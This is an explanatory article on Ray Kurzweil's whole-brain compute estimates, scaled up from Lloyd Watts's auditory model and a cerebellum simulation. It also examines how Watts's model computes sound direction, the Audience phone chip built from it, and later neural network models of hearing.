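# Whole-brain compute estimates based on models of the auditory pathway and the cerebellum

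## The two estimates and how they were calculated

A whole-brain compute estimate is a figure for how much computing power a machine would need to match what a human brain does. Researchers have published such figures for decades. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report on the prospects of copying a brain into software, collected more than a dozen published estimates of the brain's speed or memory. The speeds range from about 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second.

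Two well-known estimates near the low end of that range come from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In chapter 3 of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he scaled up the engineer Lloyd Watts's software model of human hearing and a University of Texas simulation of a small piece of the cerebellum, each to the size of a whole brain. The first gave about 10^14 calculations per second and the second about 10^15. In both cases he assumed that the computation needed to run a program that does the job of one part of the brain is a guide to how much the rest would need.

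### Scaling up from a part

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, calls this way of estimating the functional method. The estimator finds a portion of the brain whose function artificial systems can already approximate, and scales up from there. As a formula:

whole-brain figure = cost of the regional model ÷ region share

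The region share is the fraction of the whole brain that the modelled region makes up, measured by neurons, synapses or mass. If the region is a thousandth of the brain, the estimator multiplies the model's compute by a thousand. An error in either the share or the model's compute puts the estimate off by the same factor, so a share that is ten times too small makes the whole-brain estimate ten times too large.

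The main alternative is what Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method. (Both names came from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.) This method estimates the compute needed to model the brain's mechanisms, its neurons and synapses, in enough detail to reproduce the brain's performance, without considering what any region is for. Nobody knows how much detail is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the compute needed at several levels of detail. A model that groups neurons into 10^8 populations with 10^13 connections, and updates each connection a hundred times a second, needs about 10^15 floating-point operations per second. One that splits the neurons into 10^15 electrical compartments and updates them ten thousand times a second needs about 10^22.

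The functional method is attractive because it seems to avoid this choice. If the program localizes sounds as well as a person does, it evidently contains enough detail for that task. But neither method gives the minimum computing power the task requires. Carlsmith points out that the most efficient way to perform a task may resemble neither the brain's way nor that of today's software. A well-founded estimate of either kind would show that a certain amount of computing power is enough for someone who had the right program, which may be very hard to write.

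Kurzweil counts in calculations per second (cps), a loose measure in which one calculation is roughly one computer instruction or one arithmetic step. Carlsmith counts in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which are operations such as addition and multiplication on numbers in a form similar to scientific notation. There is no exact conversion between the two. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a review of Kurzweil's latest book by a retired specialist in fast code, calls a calculation "a pretty slippery item" because, on an old mainframe, moving a word into a register might take one clock cycle and adding two registers might take six. Kurzweil admits in an endnote that instructions per second and calculations per second differ slightly, but judges them close enough for estimates to the nearest power of ten. That seems fair, since a factor of six is small beside the other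 uncertainties here.

Besides performing enough operations per second, a computer must store enough data and move it quickly enough to keep its processors from sitting idle. Carlsmith's figures assume adequate memory and bandwidth. Kurzweil estimates memory separately, putting the brain's functional memory at 10^13 bits.

### The hearing pathway and the cerebellum

Sound enters the nervous system at the cochlea, a coiled, fluid-filled tube in the inner ear. A membrane along the coil vibrates at a different place for each pitch, and hair cells on the membrane turn the vibration into nerve signals, so the ear sorts sound into frequency channels before the brain receives it. The auditory nerve carries those channels to the cochlear nucleus in the brainstem, where different cell types respond to different features of the signal, such as the start of a sound.

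The next stage is the superior olive, a group of brainstem nuclei where signals from the two ears first meet. A sound from the left reaches the left ear well under a thousandth of a second before the right. Some cells in the superior olive are sensitive to this gap, called the interaural time difference, which the brain uses to locate the sound. Other cells compare loudness at the two ears. The results travel up to the inferior colliculus in the midbrain, then through the thalamus to the auditory cortex in the temporal lobe.

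The cerebellum lies at the back of the skull, below the main hemispheres. It coordinates and times movements and helps correct those that go wrong. It fills about a tenth of the brain's volume but holds roughly three quarters of its neurons. Nearly all of these are granule cells, which are among the smallest neurons in the body.

Two kinds of fibre carry signals into the cerebellar cortex. Mossy fibres carry information about the body, the senses and intended movements to the granule cells. Each granule cell receives input from only a handful of mossy fibres and sends out a thin fibre that passes many Purkinje cells. Purkinje cells are large neurons that provide the output of the cerebellar cortex, and each one combines many thousands of granule-cell inputs. Climbing fibres skip the granule cells. They come from the inferior olive, which is a different structure from the superior olive, and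 wind around the Purkinje cells, each of which normally has just one climbing fibre. In an influential theory of the cerebellum, the climbing fibre guides learning by firing when a movement has gone wrong, which changes the strength of the granule-cell connections that were active at the time.

Kurzweil remarks that the cerebellum repeats a basic wiring pattern billions of times. This uniformity is a decent reason to extrapolate from a small piece of the cerebellum to the whole of it, but it doesn't justify extrapolating to the rest of the brain.

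### Kurzweil's arithmetic

The auditory calculation goes as follows. Watts's group had written software that re-creates parts of the hearing pathway, and one of its jobs was to work out where a sound comes from. By Kurzweil's account, Watts estimated that localizing sounds at human level takes 10^11 cps. Kurzweil then states that the regions of auditory cortex responsible for this processing contain "at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons". Dividing gives

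10^11 cps ÷ 0.001 = 10^14 cps.

Kurzweil reports 10^14 as a ballpark figure, but the words "at least" make it an upper bound if taken literally. The calculation divides by the share, so a larger share gives a lower estimate, and a share of 1 percent would give 10^13. The sentence also assigns the work to the cortex, although the comparison between the ears starts in the brainstem, so it is somewhat unclear which neurons should be counted.

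The 10^11 figure is hard to trace because Kurzweil attaches no endnote to it. The nearby notes cite a 1993 paper by Watts on simulating networks of spiking neurons, a 2000 paper on a mathematical model of the cochlea, and a 2003 patent application on measuring time delays between sensors, but Kurzweil connects none of them with the figure. The figure is Watts's estimate of the computation that human-level performance would require, and Kurzweil does not present it as a measurement of a running program. It is up to a hundred times the speed the same chapter gives for a 2005 personal computer. In one of the notes, Kurzweil discloses that he was an adviser to Audience, the company Watts founded to turn this research into products.

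For the cerebellum Kurzweil is briefer still. The whole estimate takes two sentences and has no endnote of its own. The Texas simulation represented a region of 10^4 neurons and required about 10^8 cps, so each neuron cost about 10^4 cps. For a brain of 10^11 neurons,

10^4 cps per neuron × 10^11 neurons = 10^15 cps.

The cerebellum estimate uses the same formula, but the region it scales up from is a much smaller share of the brain. Ten thousand neurons are one ten-millionth of the brain's 10^11, so the multiplier is ten million, compared with a thousand for the auditory estimate.

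Kurzweil calculates his cerebellar estimate by multiplying the compute needed per neuron by the number of neurons, which is how a mechanistic estimate works. This fits poorly with his description of all his regional estimates as based on functional simulation, which he defines as reproducing what a region does without simulating each neuron and connection.

The figure of 10^4 cps per neuron is also very low. Later in the chapter, Kurzweil gives each neuron about 1,000 connections and lets each connection act 200 times a second, which makes 200,000 synaptic events per neuron per second. At 10^4 cps, the simulation could do only one calculation for every twenty events. It must have had far fewer connections per neuron, updated them far less often, or both. The figure of 10^15 cps therefore extends to the whole brain whatever simplifications the Texas programmers made in simulating a small patch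 of cerebellum.

Kurzweil compares these two figures with a third, the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of about 10^14 instructions per second, which Moravec scaled up by weight from the image processing of the retina. Kurzweil argues that getting similar answers from different methods "corroborates the approach". The agreement does lend some support, since the models came from different people with different purposes, but the inputs are loose enough that it could be partly luck. If he had put the auditory share at 1 percent, and the Texas group had used ten times as much computing for each neuron, the two results would have been 10^13 and 10^16, a thousandfold difference.

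### Why the working figure became 10^16

Kurzweil arrived at a range of 10^14 to 10^15 cps but adopted "a more conservative figure of 10^16 cps", citing "the early stage of human-brain reverse engineering". The higher figure is conservative because a brain that requires more compute would take longer to match, so overestimating the requirement makes the forecast date later. The extra factor of 10 to 100 is a safety margin, for which he offers no calculation.

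Sandberg and Bostrom list an estimate of 2×10^16 that Kurzweil published in 1999, which he calculated by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second. He used the same value, as "20 million billion calculations per second", in Edge's *The Singularity*. The regional estimates of 2005 were 20 to 200 times lower than this figure, which he had been using for years, and the margin he added brought his estimate back to within a factor of two of it.

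The 2005 chapter reuses the count of neurons and connections for a different purpose, to estimate the compute needed to copy a particular person's memories and personality. Kurzweil thinks functional simulation is enough to re-create human pattern recognition, intellect and emotional intelligence, but that such a copy might require simulating individual neurons and even parts of neurons. He multiplies 10^14 connections by 200 events per second, rounds the result to 10^16 synaptic transactions per second, and assumes 1,000 calculations per transaction. This gives 10^19 cps, which he regards as an upper bound.

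### From a brain figure to a date

Kurzweil used the estimates to forecast when computers would match the brain's computing capacity. He plotted how much computing a fixed sum of money buys, extended the curve, and found the year when it reached the brain's requirement. He estimated that a 2005 personal computer provided a little over 10^9 cps, and his curve reached 10^16 cps in 2025. He then moved the date earlier because he thought specialized chips could improve price-performance a thousandfold and the idle capacity of computers on the internet could add another factor of 100 to 1,000. He expected hardware with human brain capacity to be available for $1,000 by around 2020, and the software to take about a decade longer. He expected supercomputers to pass 10^16 cps sooner, early in the 2010s. IBM's Blue Gene/L, then under construction, was due to reach 3.6×10^14 cps, which was already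 above the auditory estimate.

Kurzweil also uses the brain figure in dating the book's central prediction, the Singularity, which he places in 2045. The Singularity is his name for a vast expansion of human intelligence through merger with machines. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, concludes that the date rests largely on extrapolating hardware, together with a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society. In the book's endnotes, Kurzweil multiplies 10^16 cps per person by ten billion people to get 10^26 cps for all human thought. He projects that in the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps and the world will spend $10^12 a year on computing, which comes to 10^35 cps, a billion times the capacity of all human brains together. The ratio would be a hundred billion with the auditory estimate in place of 10^16, and a million with the upper bound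 of 10^19.

This sensitivity did not trouble Kurzweil, because he expected exponential growth in computing to limit even large errors to modest delays. If computing per dollar doubles every year, an error of a factor of 1,000 means a delay of ten doublings, or ten years. He shortened this to eight because he expected the doubling time to shrink. An error of a factor of a million would mean a delay of about fifteen years, and a factor of a billion about twenty-one.

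Computing per dollar has grown more slowly than that. Kurzweil reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when the earlier book came out. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in some eighteen years, or about one every sixteen months. At this pace, an error of a factor of 1,000 corresponds to about thirteen years of progress instead of eight.

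The choice between 10^14 and 10^16 also affects how accurate Kurzweil's forecast looks. In a Science Friday interview about the 2024 book, he put the last machine on his price chart at 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, so a thousand dollars bought about 1.35×10^14 cps in 2023. That meets the auditory estimate but is about seventy-five times lower than the 10^16 he had adopted. Even this figure may overstate the trend, because the last two points on the chart are for Google's specialized AI chips. Customers can rent these chips but not buy them, as *Will our children become cyborgs?* notes, so their price is partly guesswork. The supercomputer forecast was more accurate, with IBM's Sequoia reaching about 10^16 cps by 2012.

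Carlsmith notes that the standard objection to such forecasts is that a computer fast enough to run a mind is useless without the program. Kurzweil recognized this and spent all of chapter 4 on software. A brain-sized compute figure also leaves out training, which in modern machine learning takes far more computation than running the trained system.

### Later use of the figures

The Uncertain Future, a forecasting website that asked visitors how much computing a simulated brain would need, offered the auditory and cerebellar estimates as one of two starting points. It gave the range as 100 to 1,000 teraflops (10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s), treating Kurzweil's calculations as floating-point operations without saying so. It compared this range with the ten fastest supercomputers of 2008 and implied that sufficient hardware existed or soon would. Visitors could also load the site's interpretation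 of Kurzweil's view, a bell curve over powers of ten centred on 10^14.5 with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Kurzweil's own working figure of 10^16 is 1.5 standard deviations above the centre of that curve.

The other starting point, listed under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name, was centred on 19.3. It came from the Blue Brain project, a Swiss effort with IBM to simulate a rat-sized cortical column in fine biological detail.

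That column had 10,000 neurons, the same number as the Texas simulation, but the project planned to run it on a machine capable of 22.8×10^12 FLOP/s. Per neuron, this is more than 200,000 times the Texas figure. The two programs differed in how much of each neuron they represented, and that difference alone determines whether 2008 hardware could match a brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom did not include either of Kurzweil's regional estimates. Their table has his 1999 neuron count and retina-based figures from Moravec and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, but no row for hearing or the cerebellum.

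Kurzweil later returned to the lower number. In *About The Author*, on the website for his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*, he recalls that the 2005 book derived a figure of about 10^14 cps and used a range of 10^14 to 10^16 "to be conservative". This account leaves out the 10^15 estimate based on the cerebellum. He adds that the new book derives 10^14 again, this time from his theory that the neocortex consists of some 300 million pattern recognizers. That works out to roughly 300,000 calculations per second for each recognizer. Unlike the earlier estimates, this one does not come from scaling up a working model of a brain region.

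*Will our children become cyborgs?* notes that the 2024 book stays with 10^14, down from 10^16. In excerpts in Live Forever Club's *the singularity is nearer*, Kurzweil recalls a 1993 debate with his mentor, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which he argued that about 10^14 cps was needed to begin emulating human intelligence. A review by ICNS also fits this figure, since it puts supercomputers that perform 10^18 operations per second at about 10,000 times the speed of the brain. The one figure that disagrees comes from the Science Friday interview, where Kurzweil spoke of needing "about a trillion calculations per second", or 10^12. He may have misspoken, since a hundred trillion would agree with everything else he has published on the subject since 2012.

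## Watts's engineered model of the auditory pathway

Lloyd Watts began studying the mechanics of hearing in 1989 as a doctoral student at Caltech, where he worked with Carver Mead, an engineer known for electronic circuits that imitate nerve tissue. He continued this work at Interval Research, Paul Allen's private laboratory, and founded Audience in 2000. In *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience* (2007), Watts dates the basic work on the model to 1998–2002.

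Watts set out his method in a 2003 paper, *Visualizing Complexity in the Brain*, which Kurzweil quotes at length. He wanted to start at the ear, where physiologists understood the system well, and work inward, checking each stage against measurements of the real one. The program had to run in real time so that its builders could try it on live sound, which would include difficult inputs they would not have thought to test. He also warned against copying structures whose purpose nobody understood. The resulting functional model reproduces what each region does to its signals but leaves out the individual neurons.

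### How the model turns sound into a direction

The input is the sound wave at each ear, a single changing pressure. The cochlea stage splits it into many parallel signals, one for each narrow band of frequencies. Watts, Massie and colleagues (2008), in *Voice Processor based on the Human Hearing System*, describe Audience's commercial version of this stage as a modification of a filter cascade designed by the engineer Richard Lyon. In a cascade, sound passes along a chain of simple filters with the highest-pitched first, much as a wave in the cochlea travels from the end of the membrane that responds to high pitches toward the end that responds to low ones. A standard filter of this kind computes each new output from its three latest inputs and its own two previous outputs:

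y[n] = b₀x[n] + b₁x[n−1] + b₂x[n−2] − a₁y[n−1] − a₂y[n−2]

Here x is the input, y is the output, n counts the samples, and the five constants set which frequency the filter responds to most strongly and how sharply it is tuned. The program takes one channel from each point along the chain.

A real cochlea also compresses loudness. According to Columbia University lecture slides, people can hear amplitudes over a range of about five million to one, far more than the firing rate of a nerve fibre can span. For example, taking the cube root of every amplitude would shrink the range to about 170 to one. Kurzweil lists compression among the features of Watts's cochlea model, along with automatic gain control and masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one of similar pitch.

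The cochlear nucleus receives the channels from one ear and outputs several transformed copies, because its cell types respond differently to the same nerve signals. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare match each type with its response to a short tone. Bushy cells respond much like the nerve fibres, which preserves the fine timing that the next stage needs. Octopus cells fire at the start of the tone, and multipolar cells fire at regular intervals while it lasts.

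Watts followed a 1998 account of these cells by the physiologist Eric Young. As Kurzweil summarizes it, they detect the energy in each channel, sudden sounds that cover many frequencies, the slow rise and fall of loudness (the envelope), and edges and notches in the spectrum. Notches help listeners judge how high a sound's source is, because the folds of the outer ear weaken different frequencies depending on the source's height. A program can imitate some of these cells with little computation. For example, it can subtract each channel's recent average from its current value, add up the increases across channels, and signal an onset when the sum passes a threshold.

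From there the signals go to the superior olive. One part of it, the medial superior olive, processes the interaural time difference. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress published the classic account of how it does this. He proposed a row of neurons that each receive a fibre from each ear. The fibres differ in length, so the signals arrive with different delays, and each neuron fires only when both signals reach it at the same moment. If a sound comes from the left, the most active neuron will be the one whose wiring delays the left signal just enough for the right to catch up. That neuron's position in the row indicates the direction of the sound.

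In a program, this becomes a cross-correlation. For each channel and each candidate delay τ, the program computes

C(τ) = Σ L(t − τ) × R(t)

where L and R are the left and right signals and the sum runs over a short stretch of time t. C is largest when τ equals the interaural time difference. The Columbia slides give 700 microseconds as the greatest difference that an adult head produces and about 10 microseconds as the accuracy people achieve, so a program that tests every delay from −700 to +700 in steps of 10 needs 141 of them.

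Kurzweil cites an experiment on chickens that found brainstem neurons tuned to different delays, as Jeffress's scheme requires. Mammals may work differently. In recordings from guinea pigs and gerbils in the early 2000s, many cells responded best to delays near or beyond the largest that the animal's head can produce. This suggests that these species compare the overall activity on the two sides of the brain instead of identifying which cell in a row is most active.

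The neighbouring lateral superior olive compares loudness at the two ears. The ear on the same side excites its cells and the other ear inhibits them, so they fire more when the sound is louder on their side. A functional model can compute the output for each channel simply as log L − log R, where L and R here are the loudness at the left and right ears. The loudness difference is most useful at high frequencies, because the head blocks short sound waves while long ones bend around it.

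Both sets of results go to the inferior colliculus, where, according to Kurzweil, the model performs "normalizations and adjustments". He doesn't specify these, but a correlation needs normalizing for loudness. If a sound becomes twice as loud at both ears, every product L × R quadruples, even though the source has not moved. Dividing C by the overall strength of the two signals removes this effect.

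### What ran, what was tested and what was planned

Watts's demonstrations in 2001 and 2002 covered a good part of this chain. He lists a live display of the cochlea's output, maps of time and level differences between the ears, detection of several pitches at once, and correlograms, which plot how the signal in each channel repeats over time. *Real-time, high-resolution simulation of the auditory pathway* (Watts, 2010) adds the major cell types of the cochlear nucleus and both parts of the superior olive, all running live on a notebook computer. Watts based the pitch detector on cells recorded in the inferior colliculus and the auditory cortex, so it is the closest thing to a cortical stage on either list.

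It is much harder to say how well these programs matched the brain. Watts writes that eight leading auditory neuroscientists helped, and that his group validated each model with the scientists who had done the original research. The 2007 paper contains no scores from this validation, only worked examples, such as the model's response to a sound on the right of a pair of microphones, and the separate pitches of a man and a woman speaking together. The software behaves sensibly in these examples, but a claim of human-level localization would require measuring its errors in degrees for many directions, with noise and echoes present, and comparing them with listeners' errors in the same conditions.

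Having the original researchers check the model is better than having nobody check it, but this mostly tests the program against a theory of a region, or against a few measurements chosen on the basis of that theory, instead of against everything the region does. An expert on octopus cells can tell a programmer that the simulated ones fire too late, but can't point out a function of the real cells that nobody has discovered.

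Kurzweil describes the testing in stronger terms. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he credits Watts with a detailed model of "about fifteen regions" and reports that Watts ran psychoacoustic tests (tests of what listeners can hear and tell apart) on it, with results "very similar" to those for people. In 2005 he wrote that the software could match the intricacies found in subtle experiments on human hearing. He doesn't name a test or give a figure in either passage. Watts may well have run such tests, but these descriptions don't show how many there were, how hard they were or how close the results came.

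The claim that the software could pick out one speaker against background noise is better supported. Watts shows a recording of a voice on a street corner, mixed with a nearby conversation, a passing car and a ringing phone, and then the same voice after the software has removed the other sounds. The software did this in real time on a handset. Kurzweil also says that Watts used the model to prepare sound for speech recognizers. Audience did work on speech recognition in noise from 2002 to 2004, but then gave it a lower priority because it judged clearer phone calls to be more commercially valuable. Watts reports no recognition scores from that period.

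The cortical part of Watts's model was mostly a plan. In a set of workshop slides that reuse the title *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience*, Watts (2008) assigns a function to each level of the pathway. He lists sensory processing, feature detection and correlation for the levels below the cortex. For the cortex, he lists pattern matching, forming and discarding hypotheses, tracking objects, associative memory and "HMM/Viterbi search", an engineering technique that speech recognizers of the period used to find the most likely sequence of words. These are reasonable guesses about what a cortex must do, but Watts borrowed them from software, whereas recordings from identified cell types supported the brainstem stages.

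Watts also pushed back his timetable. In the 2007 paper, he thought a realistic model of the whole pathway might be complete between 2015 and 2020, given a decade of work by a large team. *Reverse-Engineering the Human Auditory Pathway* (Watts, 2012) reports that brain imaging and electrode recordings had by then identified cortical regions for separating mixed sounds, understanding speech and responding to music. Watts thought the computers of the day could run models of such processes side by side, but he expected much discovery and programming over the following decade. In the abstract of a 2012 lecture with the same title, he allowed fifteen years.

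### What the computation costs

Kurzweil gives no breakdown of the 10^11 calculations per second that he attributes to Watts, but a rough one is possible. Suppose that each ear has 500 channels and the program handles 100,000 samples per second, so each sample lasts 10 microseconds and the delays line up with whole samples. The filter equation above takes five multiplications and four additions or subtractions. If compression and gain control take as many operations again, the total is about 20 per channel per sample. Suppose also that each of five cell types in the cochlear nucleus takes 10 operations, each delay in the correlation takes three (one to multiply the two signals and two to keep a running sum), and comparing levels takes 10.

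| Stage | Calculation | Operations per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cochlea | 2 ears × 500 channels × 100,000 samples × 20 | 2 × 10^9 |
| Cochlear nucleus | 2 ears × 500 channels × 5 cell types × 100,000 samples × 10 | 5 × 10^9 |
| Time differences | 500 channels × 141 delays × 100,000 samples × 3 | 2.1 × 10^10 |
| Level differences | 500 channels × 100,000 samples × 10 | 5 × 10^8 |
| Total | | about 2.9 × 10^10 |

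The total for 500 channels is about 3 × 10^10, but the choice of 500 is arbitrary. Cariani, Oxenham and Tramo estimate in *The Auditory System* that the cochlea has about 3,000 sensory elements, which feed about 30,000 nerve fibres. With 3,000 channels, the total rises to 1.7 × 10^11. So 10^11 is a plausible estimate of the computation needed to locate sounds by this method at roughly the ear's resolution.

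Nearly three quarters of the total comes from the correlation, however, and a programmer can avoid most of that computation. In a patent application that Kurzweil cites, Watts describes another way to measure the delay. The program splits each signal into frequency channels, finds a distinctive feature in a channel from each sensor, matches the two features and subtracts their times. If each channel yields 500 such features a second and matching one takes 20 operations, this method needs 500 × 500 × 20, or five million, operations per second, about 4,000 times fewer than the correlation. If the mammalian brain compares only the two sides, a program that did the same could use two delays instead of 141, which would reduce the computation in this stage by a factor of 70. All three methods measure the same quantity, but they may not handle noise and echoes equally well.

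The speed of the computers Watts used also puts an upper limit on how much computation his software needed. In the 2012 paper he recalls that by 2003, single-core 1.4 GHz machines could run and display the cochlea and brainstem processes in real time, in isolation, at "near biological resolution". A 1.4 GHz processor runs 1.4 × 10^9 cycles per second. Ordinary code performs roughly one arithmetic operation per cycle, and the best-optimized code of that period could perform about four. Each process therefore needed at most 1.4 to 5.6 × 10^9 operations per second, which is between a seventieth and an eighteenth of 10^11. Even if each of the fifteen regions Kurzweil counts had needed its own computer, the total would have been between 2 × 10^10 and 8 × 10^10 operations per second.

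This means that no single machine of that kind could have run a program that needed 10^11. Watts's figure of 10^11 is still consistent with this, since he was estimating what human-level performance would take and may have allowed for work that his demonstrations left out. Scaling up from the running software with Kurzweil's multiplier of a thousand would give a whole-brain figure somewhat below his 10^14.

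A more faithful model of the ear can require far more computation. An abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a US National Institutes of Health project to build a model of the human ear that would give researchers results in real time, where accurate models took days. The project built partly on a model of the auditory nerve that reproduced details such as how the pitch of a fibre's response glides over time. Watts kept the details he thought mattered for the later stages, and the small amount of computation his model needs depends on his having chosen the right ones.

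### Watts's own figure for the whole brain

On one of the 2008 slides, under the question of whether anyone knows enough about the brain to build one, Watts lists about 10^11 neurons, 10^14 synapses and 10^16 operations per second. He did not get the compute figure by scaling up his auditory software, and it is a hundred times the figure Kurzweil derived from Watts's work.

The slide does not show how the 10^16 figure was derived. It cites a 1998 work by Hans Moravec, but Moravec's estimate was about 10^14 instructions per second. The most likely explanation is a count of synapses, because 10^14 synapses that each act 100 times a second give exactly 10^16. Kurzweil's 2005 count of synaptic events came to the same number. Watts also showed Kurzweil's 1999 chart of computing power, under the heading "Brain-like Computing Capability by 2025", so Watts may have adopted a figure already in circulation.

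The 10^16 on the slide doesn't independently support the auditory estimate. It looks like a mechanistic estimate, built up from synapses. Watts, who knew the auditory software best, had a functional estimate available but used a number a hundred times higher. However, one line on a slide isn't enough to show that he had rejected the lower figure.

### From a model of hearing to a chip for phones

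Audience's first product was a chip that removed background noise from mobile phone calls. It used two microphones, and Watts describes its processing in five steps. The first, which the company called the Fast Cochlea Transform, splits the sound into frequency channels. The second measures features of each piece of sound, including its pitch, when it starts and where it comes from. The third groups pieces with similar features into streams, which are assumed to have a single source. The fourth selects the stream to keep, which in a phone call is the caller's voice, and the fifth turns the selected channels back into an ordinary audio signal.

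The cochlear filters are the part of Audience's chip that most clearly comes from the model. Most audio software used the fast Fourier transform, which splits sound into short blocks and computes the frequencies in each, typically every 10 milliseconds. Audience's transform updated with every sample. Watts illustrates the difference with a recording of speech and a loud siren. The block method blurs the two together, while Audience's transform shows the siren's path separately from the harmonics of the voice, so the software can remove the siren. The chip also kept pitch, onsets and spatial cues, the kinds of information that the brainstem stages extract.

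Watts openly acknowledges that the chip uses ordinary digital numbers and fast silicon, whereas the brain computes with spikes and slow cells. The chip's last step has no counterpart in the brain, which doesn't need to turn what it hears back into sound. These differences are hard to reconcile with his remark to MIT Technology Review's *Clear Calls* (2008) that the technology "literally replicates the human hearing system".

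Dynastat, a speech-testing laboratory, ran a quantitative listening test of the product in March 2008. The published accounts of the scientific model include no such test. Listeners rated speech on a five-point scale, with the noise suppression on and off, against six kinds of noise that included music and a single competing voice. Watts, Massie and colleagues report that the chip raised the average rating by 0.77 points, about as much as lowering the noise by 9 decibels. Audience had led the work on the test standard. The company also claimed to suppress 25 decibels of noise, compared with the 6 to 12 that MIT Technology Review gives for conventional methods.

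These are good results for a phone, but they measure whether people like the processed speech, not whether the software locates or separates sounds as people do. A noise suppressor could score well using methods unrelated to the brain. Several chip makers were developing rival products at the time.

Watts had expected brain-like algorithms to need special hardware because of their heavy computing load, and had told investors so. By 2006 he found that customers would take the product as either a chip or software for the phone's existing processor, and that the choice depended more on practical matters, such as whether the phone could accept a second microphone. Phone processors at the time ran at a few hundred million cycles per second. Separating one nearby voice from street noise therefore took well under a hundredth of 10^11 operations per second, although this is an easier task than locating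 any sound in any room.

Sharp put the chip in a phone for the Japanese market in April 2008. Within a few years, Audience's processors were in about 50 phone models, according to Greenemeier's *Mimicking Ear Makes Mobile Calls Clear*. Watts told Greenemeier that the company had started with the general question of how the brain separates sounds and only then found the answer useful for reducing noise.

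### What later work has added

The cochlea stage of Watts's model has held up well, and other groups now also run cochlea models in real time. Western Sydney University's *Modelling the Human Auditory System*, a page about one of these models, credits Watts as the first to use a particular Ella Fitzgerald and Louis Armstrong recording in a live demonstration.

Understanding of the cochlear nucleus has changed more. Kurzweil quoted the neurobiologist Gordon Shepherd describing it as "one of the best understood regions of the brain". Octopus cells seemed especially simple because they add up signals from many frequencies and fire if enough arrive within about a millisecond. Earlier researchers had looked for working inhibitory connections onto these cells and found none, so models of them left inhibition out.

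In *An anatomical and physiological basis for flexible coincidence detection*, Kreeger, Honnuraiah and colleagues (2025) found the missing inhibition in mice. They counted, on average, about 1,035 excitatory synapses from the auditory nerve and 354 inhibitory synapses per octopus cell. Most of the inhibitory synapses are on the dendrites, the branches that collect a cell's input. Octopus cells leak so much current that an inhibitory signal fades before it reaches the cell body, where researchers place their electrodes. When the team used drugs to reduce the leak, they could detect the signals. Strychnine, which blocks this type of inhibition, abolished them.

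In the team's experiments and simulations, the inhibition changes how excitation adds up on its way to the cell body. This lets the cell respond both to the start of a sound and to changes in frequency while the sound continues. A simple onset detector like the one described earlier responds only to the start. Making it respond to frequency changes as well might take only a few more operations per channel, so a functional model would probably need little extra compute. A cell-level simulation, which updates every synapse, would have to include a third more synapses for each octopus cell. A more serious problem than the added compute is that, before this discovery, a program could have passed every test specialists knew how to set and still have lacked part of what the cells do.

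Engineers have also begun to include signals that travel from the brain back toward the ear. Audience's chain runs one way, from the microphones to the outgoing voice, but in animals the superior olive also sends fibres down to the cochlea. Harczos and Zirn (2026), in *Advances in Embedded Systems and Signal Processing in Auditory and Audiological Research*, describe a system by Durstewitz and colleagues that includes such feedback. Its mechanical cochlea is a set of microscopic beams that each vibrate at their own frequency, and heating adjusts how strongly and selectively they respond. The beams feed a model of the lateral superior olive and the nucleus that inhibits it.

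Durstewitz and colleagues combined measured responses from the beams with simulations and found that feedback from the model olive could correct manufacturing mismatches between the left and right sensors. The feedback could also shift the range of level differences to which the simulated cells responded. Unlike Watts, they modelled the olive at the level of currents through cell membranes, which takes more computation per cell. But their cochlea needs no digital arithmetic to separate frequencies, and separating frequencies accounts for about half of the two billion operations per second in the first row of the table above.

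## Hearing models tested against human listeners

The published accounts of Watts's model do not compare its errors with those of human listeners. Since 2020, Josh McDermott's laboratory at MIT has repeatedly made such comparisons, using artificial neural networks instead of hand-designed stages. A neural network is a program whose layers each multiply their inputs by stored numbers, called weights, and add up the results. A training procedure adjusts the weights, example by example, until most of the network's answers are right.

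McDermott's group trains each network to do a task, such as finding a sound's direction, and never to imitate people. The group then runs the trained network through experiments that other researchers designed for human listeners. If the network makes the same errors as people, those errors can't come from fitting it to the human results.

### Learning to locate sounds in virtual rooms

*Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted* (Francl and McDermott, 2020; final version 2022) described the first of these localization models. Francl and McDermott collected 455 everyday sounds, set 70 aside for testing, and simulated how each one would reach the ears of a mannequin in five rooms. The simulation included echoes, background noise from several directions, and the effects of the head, torso and outer ears on the sound. A simple model of the cochlea then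 split each ear's signal into 36 frequency channels. The network used these channels to assign each sound to one of 504 directions, spaced 5 degrees apart around the listener and 10 degrees apart in elevation.

On sounds left out of the training, the best networks had an average error of 4.4 degrees horizontally and 5.3 degrees vertically, not counting confusions between front and back. They also worked on recordings that Francl and McDermott made with a mannequin in a real conference room. Their accuracy there was about the same as people's in an earlier experiment, but the comparison is loose because those people listened in a quiet room without echoes.

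The networks reproduced many effects seen in human listeners. They relied mainly on time differences between the ears for low frequencies and on level differences for high ones. They were most accurate for sounds straight ahead and did better with sounds that covered a wide range of frequencies. When Francl and McDermott swapped the simulated ears for those of 45 other people, the networks could no longer estimate a sound's height but still estimated its horizontal direction well, as happens to people who wear ear moulds. The networks also showed the precedence effect, in which people hear two clicks from different places in quick succession as one click at the place of the first.

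Francl and McDermott then trained new networks in unnatural environments. Without echoes in training, the precedence effect disappeared, which supports the old idea that it is an adaptation to echoes. Removing noise or natural sounds from training also made the networks less like people, and all three changes made them less accurate in the real conference room. These human traits therefore seem to come from solving the task well in ordinary surroundings. But if most good solutions have these traits, a network that has them need not work the way the brain does, which weakens any inference about mechanism.

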